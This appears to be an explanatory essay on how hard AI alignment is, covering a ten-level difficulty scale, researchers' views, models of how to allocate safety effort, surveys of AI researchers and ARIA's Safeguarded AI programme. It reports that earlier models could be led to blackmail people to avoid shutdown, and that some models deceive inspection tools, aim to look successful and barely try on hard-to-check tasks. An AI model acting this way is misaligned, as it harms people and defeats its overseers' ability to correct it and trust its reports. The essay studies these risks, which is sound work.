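| Level | What would be enough | Why easier methods would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No special effort (1), human feedback (2) or feedback that AI helps to give (3) | Human feedback misses unusual cases |
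| 4–5 | AI that helps people judge work they can't judge alone (4) and does research on better oversight (5) | Models learn to say what their human judges will believe |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the network's internal workings | Models can deceive even when the feedback on their behaviour is perfect |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | Models hide their deception from the inspection tools |
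| 8 | A theory that predicts misalignment in advance | Abilities grow so suddenly that experiments come too late or are too dangerous |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the training of large neural networks | No change to deep learning makes it safe |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Good behaviour in tests is reasonable evidence of alignment up to level 3. From level 4, it may only show that a model has learned to please its judges. At level 8, researchers can't safely run the necessary experiments, so they would need something like a proof that a system is safe before they build it. However, the stated requirement on the scale is only theoretical understanding, which could fall well short of a proof.

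Proofs could still be useful at lower levels. Researchers at level 7 need containers that a hostile AI can't escape from, and engineers know how to verify that kind of software, having done so for the Little Bird helicopter. At level 9, one candidate to replace neural networks would be ordinary, verified code, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

The order of the levels is one person's judgement, and *Ten Levels* acknowledges that researchers disagree about which techniques fix which failures. The steps are also uneven, with large jumps expected between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. When *Ten Levels* appeared, developers were using techniques from levels 2 and 3 on their best models and researching those from levels 4 to 6.

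The difficulty also depends on what the aligned AI has to do. Aligning a superintelligence might require level 8, while aligning an AI that is only good enough to do alignment research might require level 5. Two people who agree about how AI systems behave can therefore disagree about how hard the problem is because they have different tasks in mind.

### What Anthropic's researchers think now

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has become more optimistic. His main evidence in *Alignment is not solved* comes from automated audits, in which one AI model puts another in situations that might tempt it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third model judges how it responds. By this measure, Claude improved a lot between May and November 2025. Many earlier models could be led to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and fairly simple changes to Claude's training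 reduced this kind of misbehaviour to almost zero.

However, Leike describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. He considers aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, but he is optimistic because he thinks people don't have to solve it directly. In his view, they need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work.

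His colleague Evan Hubinger is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he agrees that current models are "pretty well aligned" but argues that the difficulty could still be at the level of the Apollo programme. At the start of 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources:

- Learning to predict text could by itself produce a misaligned model (5–10%).
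- Reinforcement learning could bring out a malign character that the model had picked up from its training text (10–15%).
- Long-term tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could reward a model for gaining resources and power (20–25%).

He has since lowered the first estimate to 1–5%. Researchers have seen mild versions of the second problem, but the models were easy to catch because they often wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. He thinks the third problem has hardly had a chance to appear, because companies have done little training of that kind so far. The good news is therefore mostly about the problem he thought least likely to be serious.

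To illustrate how much recent progress should change someone's mind, suppose the three scenarios start out equally likely, and progress like that of 2025 had a 90% chance of happening in the optimistic scenario, 60% in the intermediate one and 50% in the pessimistic one. Seeing that progress should change their probabilities to 45%, 30% and 25%. The pessimistic scenario remains quite likely because it, too, may look fine at first. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful AI exists.

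Others are less optimistic. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that aim to look successful instead of succeeding, and that barely try on tasks where the result is hard to check. If this is right, Leike's plan has a serious problem, because much of alignment research is hard to check. Leike himself reports little progress on such tasks, though he thinks enough of the research has measurable results for automation to work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a middle position, that more capable models are also better aligned but the improvement isn't keeping up with the rising stakes.

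### Spreading effort and concentrating it

Suppose again that the three scenarios are equally likely, and that if nobody changes their plans, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95% in the optimistic scenario, 40% in the intermediate one and 2% in the pessimistic one. The overall chance is then about 46%. These figures are invented, but they are enough to compare policies.

As with the bell curve for difficulty, extra work helps most in the middle, but returns diminish there too, so some effort should go to the other scenarios. Suppose each doubling of the work on a scenario adds 1 percentage point in the optimistic scenario, 6 in the intermediate one and 1 in the pessimistic one. The best division makes the last researcher in each group equally useful, so the groups should be in the ratio 1:6:1. Out of 80 researchers, 60 would prepare for the intermediate scenario and 10 for each of the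 others.

This advice is for the field as a whole. A single researcher should look at what others are already doing. If 50 of the 80 researchers work on the optimistic scenario, 27 on the intermediate one and three on the pessimistic one, a newcomer would add 0.03 points to the chance of success in the optimistic scenario by working on it, 0.31 in the intermediate one or 0.42 in the pessimistic one. She should therefore work on the pessimistic scenario, even though most of the field should work on the intermediate one.

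*Ten Levels* reports similar advice from Olah, who recommends any method that lowers the risk in some scenario and that nobody would otherwise work on. A commenter on Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thought Anthropic was doing so well that it should carry on while "the rest of us should go do something else". Hubinger agreed that current investment was enough for current models but expected the problem to get harder. If he is right, departures now may leave the field short of researchers later, since new ones take years to train.

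### Preparing for the worst case

Another policy is to look only for methods that would work however hard the problem turns out to be. Its best-known advocate is Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In Christiano and Rob Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Wiblin describes ARC's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

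ARC's 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge" shows how such research works. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, so the owners want the AI to tell them whether the diamond is really there. One researcher proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a plausible way it could fail:

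1. The first proposes training the AI on questions to which the owners know the answers.
2. The second points out that the AI might learn to report whatever a person watching the camera would believe. This gives the same answers as honesty on every training question, but the wrong answer when the thief uses a picture.
3. The first researcher must now find a method that rules out this failure, and the search continues.

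Researchers can reject a proposal over a possible failure without knowing how likely the failure is or building the AI, so they can work on dangerous systems before those systems exist. Guaranteed safe AI applies the same principle by requiring a proof to hold for everything the world model allows.

The main argument for worst-case research is that a method that works in the hardest scenario also works in the easier ones. With the figures above, the world fails in 5% of optimistic cases, 60% of intermediate ones and 98% of pessimistic ones. If somebody finds a worst-case method and everyone uses it, it prevents all these failures and raises the overall chance of success by 54 points. A method that works only in the optimistic and intermediate scenarios raises it by 22 points. Worst-case research is therefore the better choice if it is more than about 40% as likely to produce a method as research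 on the easier scenarios.

That condition is demanding. If worst-case research has a 1% chance of finding its method, and research on the less general method has a 10% chance, the first is worth 0.5 points and the second 2.2. Even somebody who puts 80% on the pessimistic scenario, 15% on the intermediate one and 5% on the optimistic one should be almost indifferent, since the values are then 0.88 and 0.93 points. So to justify worst-case research, someone needs some confidence that it can succeed, as well as a belief that the problem is probably very hard.

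Researchers who favour a pragmatic approach to AI safety object that worst-case reasoning rules out useful partial methods. A filter that stops 90% of attacks fails the worst-case test because an attacker can get past it. But three such filters stop 99.9% of attacks if they fail independently. Computer security largely works this way, by making attacks harder. Even RSA, an encryption method that protects much of the internet, relies on the unproved assumption that nobody can factor large numbers quickly. These researchers would judge a method by whether it improves the current situation, even if it leaves some problems unsolved.

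The pragmatists' objection is convincing for attackers with limited resources, but weaker for a superintelligence that looks for one attack that gets past all three filters at once. They reply that defenders will have powerful AI too, so nobody should assume an all-powerful attacker. Both sides can accept worst-case research as a backup plan that doesn't require giving up filters.

### When help in one scenario is harm in another

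The calculations so far are based on the assumption that safety research never makes things worse. *Ten Levels* argues that it can. Human feedback makes a model more useful and better behaved, so companies sell it sooner and worry about it less. This is good if the feedback is enough to align the model, but otherwise the work has sped up AI progress and hidden the danger.

Suppose a technique adds 10 points to the chance of success in the intermediate scenario but subtracts 5 in the pessimistic one, by persuading people to continue when they should stop. (There are 5 points to lose only if the pessimistic scenario offers a decent chance of stopping.) The technique does more good than harm if the pessimistic scenario is less than twice as likely as the intermediate one. One reasonable person can therefore see a project as valuable while another sees it as dangerous. *Ten Levels* describes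 the result as the feeling that "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities".

A further danger arises when several companies decide independently, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Suppose only those two scenarios are possible, and the best estimate of the pessimistic one's probability is 70%, so that the technique does slightly more harm than good. Any company that mistakenly puts the probability below 67% will go ahead. If each of ten companies has a 30% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 97%.

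Critics make this kind of objection to Anthropic's portfolio. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world, partly because it believes safety researchers need them. This helps if experiments reveal the problems in time, but in a pessimistic scenario, building those models is itself the danger. One critic complained in 2023 that planning for every scenario lets Anthropic answer any argument against building larger models by pointing to a different scenario. The critic also asked how Anthropic would raise the alarm and what would make it stop.

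A later, more specific criticism is *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026). CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it wants to reach the most capable AI it can control before anyone else, then use its lead to pause for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Even if AI made 1,000 researchers ten times as productive, a month would provide only about 830 researcher-years. That might be enough to finish a nearly complete solution, but it is very little for a problem on the scale of the Apollo programme. CA23 accepts that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible.

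*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* similarly concludes that the company is doing great work if the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if it isn't. On this view, Anthropic's actions fit the optimistic and intermediate scenarios better than the pessimistic one. That is consistent with putting most effort into the intermediate scenario, but only if the work does little harm in the pessimistic one, which its critics dispute.

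### Finding out how hard the problem is

If the right action depends so heavily on the difficulty, it may be best to measure the difficulty first. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is impossible. Building advanced AI is worth 100 if alignment is possible and 0 if it isn't. Not building it is worth 60 in either case, because the world survives but gives up many benefits. Without more information, building is the better choice, with an expected value of 70. If we could first learn whether alignment is possible, we would build in 70% of cases and stop in the other 30%, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. The information is worth the difference, 18, which is a lot for research that doesn't make any AI system safer.

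But a warning helps only if researchers find the evidence and people act on it. If researchers would detect an impossible problem half the time, and governments and companies would then stop half the time, the value falls from 18 to 4.5. Because these probabilities multiply, better detection makes the ability to stop more valuable, and vice versa, so it makes little sense to work on only one.

Some researchers think that finding out how hard the problem is could be much easier than solving it, even if it is very hard. Deception or sudden changes in behaviour might show up in small, harmless systems years before they become dangerous. Hubinger wants more experiments of this kind, using models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned in a way they can detect. He then wants to use these models to study long-term, real-world tasks before companies train their main models on such tasks.

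Researchers can judge the problem's difficulty by how quickly they move from its easy parts to harder ones, but only if the difficulty rises smoothly. If everything depends on one missing piece, a team that climbs from level 1 to level 5 in five years has learned little about how long level 8 will take.

Anthropic hopes that interpretability will help determine whether a model that passes even very hard behavioural tests is aligned or an excellent deceiver. It considers this "nearly impossible" with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. This is a reason to fund interpretability even if it never leads to a proof of safety.

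### Slowing down

If technical work can't be relied on, people can try to change how the world responds to the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay series on how to solve alignment, separates the problem's technical difficulty, which nobody can change, from society's competence to deal with it. The chance of avoiding disaster depends on both:

Pr(no disaster) = Σ Pr(problem has difficulty d) × Pr(society copes with difficulty d)

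Research can tell us more about the first factor in each term but can't change it, so all action aims at the second. Carlsmith divides society's competence into three abilities: making AI systems safer, judging how dangerous they are, and holding back development when it would be unsafe. He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where touching a toxic slime releases poison gas. Explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it, and the self-control to stand still until the way is clear. Even if the lamp is weak, a better torch or more self-control can save them.

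Carlsmith warns that people who focus too much on making AI "provably safe" may neglect more ordinary but achievable improvements. He thinks extra resources should go where they most increase society's competence, and that protecting against every conceivable difficulty may be a poor goal. But he counts a new ability to formally verify AI systems among the milestones that could make the remaining work easier. He also finds it disturbing how many approaches seem to assume that everyone dies if the problem is hard.

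Slowing AI development gives researchers more time and can stop people from building a system that nobody knows how to make safe. The extra time is most useful for problems of moderate difficulty. Under the bell curve used earlier for difficulty, doubling the time available to a field of constant size raises the chance of success from 50% to 62% if the problem's median difficulty equals the effort already planned. If the median is 100 times that effort, the chance rises only from 2% to 4%.

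For very hard problems, the main benefit is therefore that nobody builds the system. In the example with three scenarios, each percentage point added to the chance of a lasting halt lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.98 points in the pessimistic scenario and 0.05 in the optimistic one, where a halt would also deny people the benefits of AI. This explains why pessimists about technical solutions tend to move towards politics. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and concludes that only a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent it.

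Optimists also have a reason to move money out of technical alignment research. According to *Ten Levels*, misuse and economic disruption become relatively more important when alignment is easy, because they remain even when AI does what its users want. Großmann's case for stronger institutions therefore has some force at both ends of the difficulty scale. Institutions have to deal with people misusing obedient AI if alignment is very easy, and prevent people from building AI that nobody can control if it is very hard.

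In 2026, people who were far from certain that AI would lead to disaster began calling for slower AI development. In January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still warning against both "doomerism" and complacency, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In September he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes a growing consensus in favour of pacing. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for "extreme caution" and said the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that broader intervention was also needed.

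Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He argues that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to brake later, when it matters most. Even someone who doesn't think alignment is nearly impossible could accept this argument, if they see a serious chance that the world will need to stop at some point and doubt that it could do so today. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expects effort to matter a great deal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his estimate that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

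Restraint is difficult when several companies and countries compete, because one careful developer can't make the others careful. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Enforcing restraint brings dangers too. In an extreme example, Carlsmith imagines a discovery that lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence capable of taking over the world. To guard against this, a government would need highly coercive control over everyone, which could do great harm if the discovery never came.

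These difficulties are a reason to start early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Suppose a working international agreement takes five years to negotiate, and clear evidence that alignment is very hard arrives two years before the first dangerous system. Governments that wait for the evidence before negotiating will have their agreement three years after that system arrives.

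## How do AI researchers rate the difficulty, importance and tractability of safety work?

Most of the views on difficulty in the last section come from people who work on AI safety. Other AI researchers may see it differently, and AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them four times since 2016. Its surveys cover the importance and difficulty of alignment but not its tractability. A smaller survey of specialists in 2025 covered the importance and tractability of 105 research areas, two of which concern provable safety.

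### Stuart Russell's problem

AI Impacts introduces its alignment questions with a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, the advocate of "provably beneficial" AI. He argues that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents then answer three questions:

- Does this argument point at an important problem?
- How valuable is work on the problem today, relative to work on other AI problems?
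- How hard is the problem, relative to other AI problems?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from October 2023. Invitations reached 18,459 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) responded, each answering a partly random selection of questions. When asked about the alignment problem, 41% called it very important and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. Compared with other problems in AI, 36% rated it harder and 21% much harder. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

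Researchers gave similar answers in 2016, when the survey had 352 respondents from two conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), two thirds considered the problem at least moderately important, but only a third considered it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. The other two thirds must have considered it less valuable. So if the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them thought the problem was at least moderately important but less valuable to work on than other problems.

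AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all its questions as identical to the earlier ones. But the summaries use different cutoffs ("at least moderately important" in 2016, "very important" in 2023), so they don't show how much opinion on alignment changed.

The most recent survey answers are from December 2024, and AI Impacts published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 19,874 people invited responded. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The year by which they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042.

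Greater danger makes alignment more important, but that doesn't mean more researchers now think it's worth working on. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect the 2026 calls for slower development.

### Why an important problem may not seem valuable to work on

The questions themselves may produce part of the gap. Only the question about value requires a comparison with other problems. A researcher who thinks alignment and nine other problems are all very important and deserve equal effort should answer "very important" to the question about importance and "as valuable" to the one about value. This could account for much of the 2023 result, but not for the 2016 result, when two thirds placed alignment below other problems.

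Low tractability could explain this, because in the three-factor formula, work on an important problem has little value if extra effort solves little of it. Most respondents in 2023 called alignment hard, but that rating doesn't measure tractability. As the bell curve for difficulty showed, a harder problem can deserve more effort or less, depending on how much people will do anyway.

The published percentages also don't show whether the people who find alignment hard are the ones who see less value in working on it. Suppose that out of 100 people, 57 call the problem harder than other problems and 30 call it more valuable. Those totals would be the same whether all 30 were among the 43 who don't call it harder, which would support the explanation, or among the 57 who do, which would count against it.

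Grace and colleagues published the anonymised individual answers, so anyone can check which case is closer to the truth. A fair test would compare people who gave the same answer about importance. Otherwise, people who find Russell's argument convincing may give high ratings on all three questions, which would hide any negative effect of difficulty.

In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming argued that a problem with large consequences is important only if somebody has a reasonable attack on it. His examples of unimportant problems were time travel, teleportation and antigravity, which physicists sensibly ignored. If respondents had used "important" in this sense, more than half of them would think that a reasonable attack on alignment exists, and the gap between their ratings of the problem's importance and of the value of working on it would be harder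 to explain. They more likely used the ordinary sense and considered whether a reasonable attack exists, if at all, when they rated that value.

Hamming's condition is different from difficulty. One researcher may think alignment is extremely hard but know a good experiment to try next, while another may think it is fairly easy but that nobody can usefully start until more advanced systems exist. The word "today" in the question may encourage respondents to think like the second researcher. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 45 years, and those in 2024 expected it in about 18. If the gap exists because respondents want to wait, it should shrink as the expected date approaches. To test Hamming's condition directly, AI Impacts would have to ask whether respondents know of a promising approach.

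Personal fit may also affect the ratings. The question is about value in general, but some people will answer with their own careers in mind. A computer vision specialist, for example, may want other people to work on alignment but have nothing to contribute herself. If fit matters, researchers in areas close to alignment should rate it as more valuable than other researchers do. Respondents also reported which area of AI they had worked in longest, so it may be possible to check this. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, since people may have chosen areas close to alignment because they already valued it.

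Finally, respondents may not have thought much about their answers. The median respondent took an estimated 16 minutes to complete the whole 2023 survey. One group was asked when machines could do every task, and its answers implied an even chance by 2047. Another group was asked nearly the same question about every occupation, and its answers implied 2116. If wording can shift answers by 69 years, respondents' answers about importance and value may well be inconsistent with each other.

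Carelessness alone, however, would produce random errors, which would not consistently favour importance over value in both 2016 and 2023. Something in the wording would also have to push answers in that direction, such as the persuasive summary just before the importance question. AI Impacts could investigate this by asking the same people the same questions a few weeks later, or by randomising the order of the questions.

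### Support for more safety research

AI Impacts also asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. In 2016, nearly half of respondents wanted it prioritised more, and 11% thought it was already prioritised too much. In 2023, 70% wanted more or much more, only slightly above the 2022 figure. The increase between 2016 and 2022 is striking because far more people worked on AI safety by the later surveys, so respondents were asking for an increase from a higher level.

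The question includes no trade-off with other uses of money or attention, which makes it easy to answer "more". It also defines safety research very broadly, as AI research that aims mainly to reduce risks rather than improve capabilities, with examples including methods for interpreting models, research on existential risks, policy research and formal verification. The 70% can therefore include someone who wants more interpretability research but considers proofs a waste of time, so it is weak evidence of support for provable safety, or for work on Russell's problem in particular.

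Many of these supporters don't want slower AI development. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Since 70% want more safety research and 65% don't prefer a slower pace, at least 35% hold both views, assuming that the two questions reached similar groups of people.

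### Who responds, and to what wording

In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents favoured giving safety more priority, but only 15% of those invited responded. Support among everyone invited would be about 10% if all the non-respondents opposed this and about 95% if they all favoured it. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 70% figure is informative about the whole group only if respondents resemble non-respondents.

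Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Most of the characteristics they compared had little connection with people's forecasts, so these differences probably didn't distort the results much. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates.

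These checks can't detect a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents with similar jobs and careers. Worried researchers, for example, may have been more likely to respond. To limit this, the organisers offered $50 and described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, but the invitations linked to earlier surveys, from which recipients could guess the questions. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample doesn't consist mainly of enthusiasts for the subject. Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety research, funded the 2023 survey. That is a reason to carefully examine the survey's questions, which are public.

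The 2024 survey's organisers think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. These researchers know the current models best, but they also have a stake in whether the public thinks alignment is nearly solved.

Another criticism is that few people see each question. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general question about human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey was asked about such outcomes in two ways, and that four different wordings gave similar medians in 2023. This is a good defence of the extinction estimates, but the alignment questions don't have four versions to compare.

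Adding research on biased AI to the survey's examples of safety research didn't significantly change support for giving safety research more priority. Larger changes to a question can have a big effect, though. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included example odds of other unlikely events. The summary of Russell's argument may have a similar but milder effect, since respondents read the case for the problem and no case against it. AI Impacts could measure this by showing half of the respondents a reply to Russell as well.

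### Specialists' ratings of 105 research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in different areas of AI safety and security about tractability. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half of those who gave their background worked in academia, and most of the others worked in industry or non-profit organisations. Respondents rated only areas they were familiar with, about five each on average.

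They marked their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

This version of tractability includes some neglectedness, because $10 million doubles the effort in an area that already gets $10 million but adds only 1% to one that gets $1 billion. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25. They ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both measures. Here are some of them, with separate ranks for each measure worked out from the published averages:

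| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (joint 1st) | 4.25 (joint 2nd) | 1st |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (joint 5th) | 4.22 (10th) | 4th |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 (joint 7th) | 3.43 (joint 46th) | 23rd |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (joint 3rd) | 2.75 (joint 71st) | 44th |
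| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (41st) | 3.33 (joint 50th) | 45th |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (43rd) | 3.09 (joint 61st) | 54th |

Practical work on detecting danger ranked highest. Tests of whether models can help with weapons, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks took second, third and fifth place. The order at the top is very uncertain because only three people rated the importance of each of the top two areas. The result for monitoring AI agents is more reliable because it is based on nine ratings that agree closely.

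The area of verifiable architectures includes guaranteed safe AI and the Bayesian guardrails that Bengio and colleagues studied. "Formal verification" covers proofs about AI models and algorithms, such as proofs that a network resists small changes in its input. Both areas rank a little below the middle on importance and lower on tractability. The people who rated them had chosen theory and provable safety as matching their expertise, and people tend to favour their own field, so a wider group might have been even less optimistic.

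But respondents disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area in the ranking. The variance of its tractability ratings was 2.97, whereas picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would give a variance of about 2. Five ratings of 5, one of 4, two of 3, one of 2 and three of 1 would produce exactly the published variance and average of 3.33. If those were the ratings, some specialists were sure that $10 million would bring significant progress and others were sure that it wouldn't.

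The average is also imprecise because it comes from only twelve ratings. Its 95% margin of error is about one point either way, giving a range of 2.3 to 4.3, and each of the 76 areas has an average tractability rating within that range. The survey therefore can't show whether a larger group of experts would rank verifiable architectures near the top or bottom for tractability.

Comparisons within a subject are more reliable, because largely the same dozen people rated all six areas of theory and provable safety. Verifiable architectures ranked first of the six on both importance and tractability. Formal verification ranked second on importance and joint third on tractability, ahead of or level with research on how an agent should reason about itself as part of the world. These rankings are somewhat encouraging for a funder who has already decided to support theoretical work.

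Combining the scores this way causes further problems. In the three-factor formula, importance and tractability are quantities, so an area that is twice as important is worth twice as much, but a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much as a rating of 2. Two areas could both get a 5 for importance when one would prevent a thousand deaths and the other a million. The ranking also depends on how the scale is numbered. Access control and verifiable architectures practically tie at 13.06, but if the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same answers would put verifiable architectures ahead by 6.8 to 6.6.

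Multiplying averages can also mislead when the two ratings are correlated. Suppose one person rates an area 5 on both measures and another rates it 1 on both. The averages are 3 and 3, so the area scores 9, but multiplying each person's ratings first and then averaging gives 13. This matters most where opinions are divided, so the score for verifiable architectures might have been noticeably higher or lower if O'Brien and colleagues had multiplied before averaging.

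The ratings give some support to one explanation of the AI Impacts results, because they show that specialists can consider a problem important and still doubt that money would achieve much soon. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the AI that guards a diamond, scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, one of the largest gaps in the ranking. It is closely related to Russell's problem, since both are about training that rewards something other than what people want. The ratings come from only eight specialists, who were answering a different question, so they can't establish why thousands of other researchers answered as they did, but they make low tractability a more plausible reason.

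Proof methods may also be useful in areas that the survey lists under security. Access control includes designing minimal, verifiable interfaces to a model's weights, and isolation is the property engineers proved for the seL4 kernel. Both areas rank in the top ten on importance, far above formal verification of AI systems. At $250,000 per researcher per year, $10 million pays for 40 person-years, twice as many as the original seL4 proof took. Specialists still gave access control one of the lowest ratings for tractability, perhaps because a data centre contains much more than a kernel. O'Brien and colleagues expect such work to need larger programmes that run for several years, so the low rating matters mainly to funders with $10 million and two years to spend it.

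## How have funders and institutes changed course as their view of feasibility changed?

The specialists in that survey judged what $10 million could achieve in two years. ARIA, the British research agency that wants to build gatekeepers, has tried a larger programme called Safeguarded AI. The Next Web (2024) reported its launch in April 2024, and ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives its budget as £59 million over four years. Two years later, ARIA had cancelled two of its three planned demonstrations, although it had become more optimistic about what AI can prove.

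### ARIA's plan in 2024

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, observes that very little research goes into quantitative guarantees, even compared with AI safety as a whole. He thought this was because most people considered them impossible or impractical. He divided their doubts into three claims and designed a part of the programme to challenge each one:

- Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. ARIA would build a language and software that experts on power grids or epidemics could use to write models and specifications. The models would also have to fit together, since a lockdown changes the demand for electricity.
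- Even with a specification, it wouldn't pay to train an AI system that provably meets it. A machine-learning team would train a controller for a complex system in simulation, with a proved bound on its risk, and show that it outperforms controllers without one.
- Even if such systems existed, nobody would use them. Other teams would get a real organisation to run one.

In one of his example specifications, there must be less than a one in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed under the AI's control who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the first applications, he wanted problems that are hard because they have many interacting parts, and he ruled out those where the science is unsettled or the outcome depends too much on tiny details. Balancing an electricity grid fits these criteria, but predicting what a new virus does to people probably doesn't.

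Dalrymple also had a political goal. He hoped scientists worldwide would come to agree that this path could protect humanity from rogue AI in less than 15 years, while providing more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. Countries and companies might then agree to follow it, and the agreement would hold because nobody would gain by leaving. (Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.)

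An invented example shows why the two numbers matter. Suppose unrestricted AI is worth 100 a year to a country for the next 50 years, but a race to build it has a 50% chance of ending in immediate disaster. Racing is then worth 2,500 on average. The safe path is worth 5 a year for the first 15 years and 100 a year for the other 35, or 3,575 in total. If leaving the agreement would start a race, the country should therefore stay. If the safe path takes 30 years instead of 15, it is worth only 2,150, and racing looks better. Racing also looks better to a country that puts the chance of disaster at 20%, because it values the race at 4,000. The plan therefore required governments to agree on the danger as well as the method.

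### The machine-learning team that ARIA didn't fund

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. The organisation would turn leading AI techniques into what ARIA (2025) called a "general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow", adapting existing models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could check. It would work under strict secrecy, since a method for making AI meet any specification also works for harmful ones. Up to five teams received money to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

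In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would soon arrive "by default". He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, which hadn't occurred to Dalrymple, and the chief executive agreed to stop.

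This is an argument about marginal value. Suppose a dedicated team would have built a good proof-searching AI in two years, and AI companies would have one in two and a half years anyway. The £18 million would then have produced it six months sooner. As AI companies get better at proofs, such a team adds less, even though proofs are becoming more feasible.

His forecast already has some support in software. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify several central guarantees of the encryption protocol behind Signal and WhatsApp in a four-week project. The agents found no new flaws. When the researchers gave them older versions with known flaws, the agents found those flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. One researcher cautioned that doing this for all the world's software is still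 a long way off.

The forecast is less convincing for the team's other tasks. A company that sells coding tools has an obvious reason to get better at proofs about code, but much less reason to build an audited model of a power grid or train a controller that comes with a certificate. Those abilities may therefore not develop by default.

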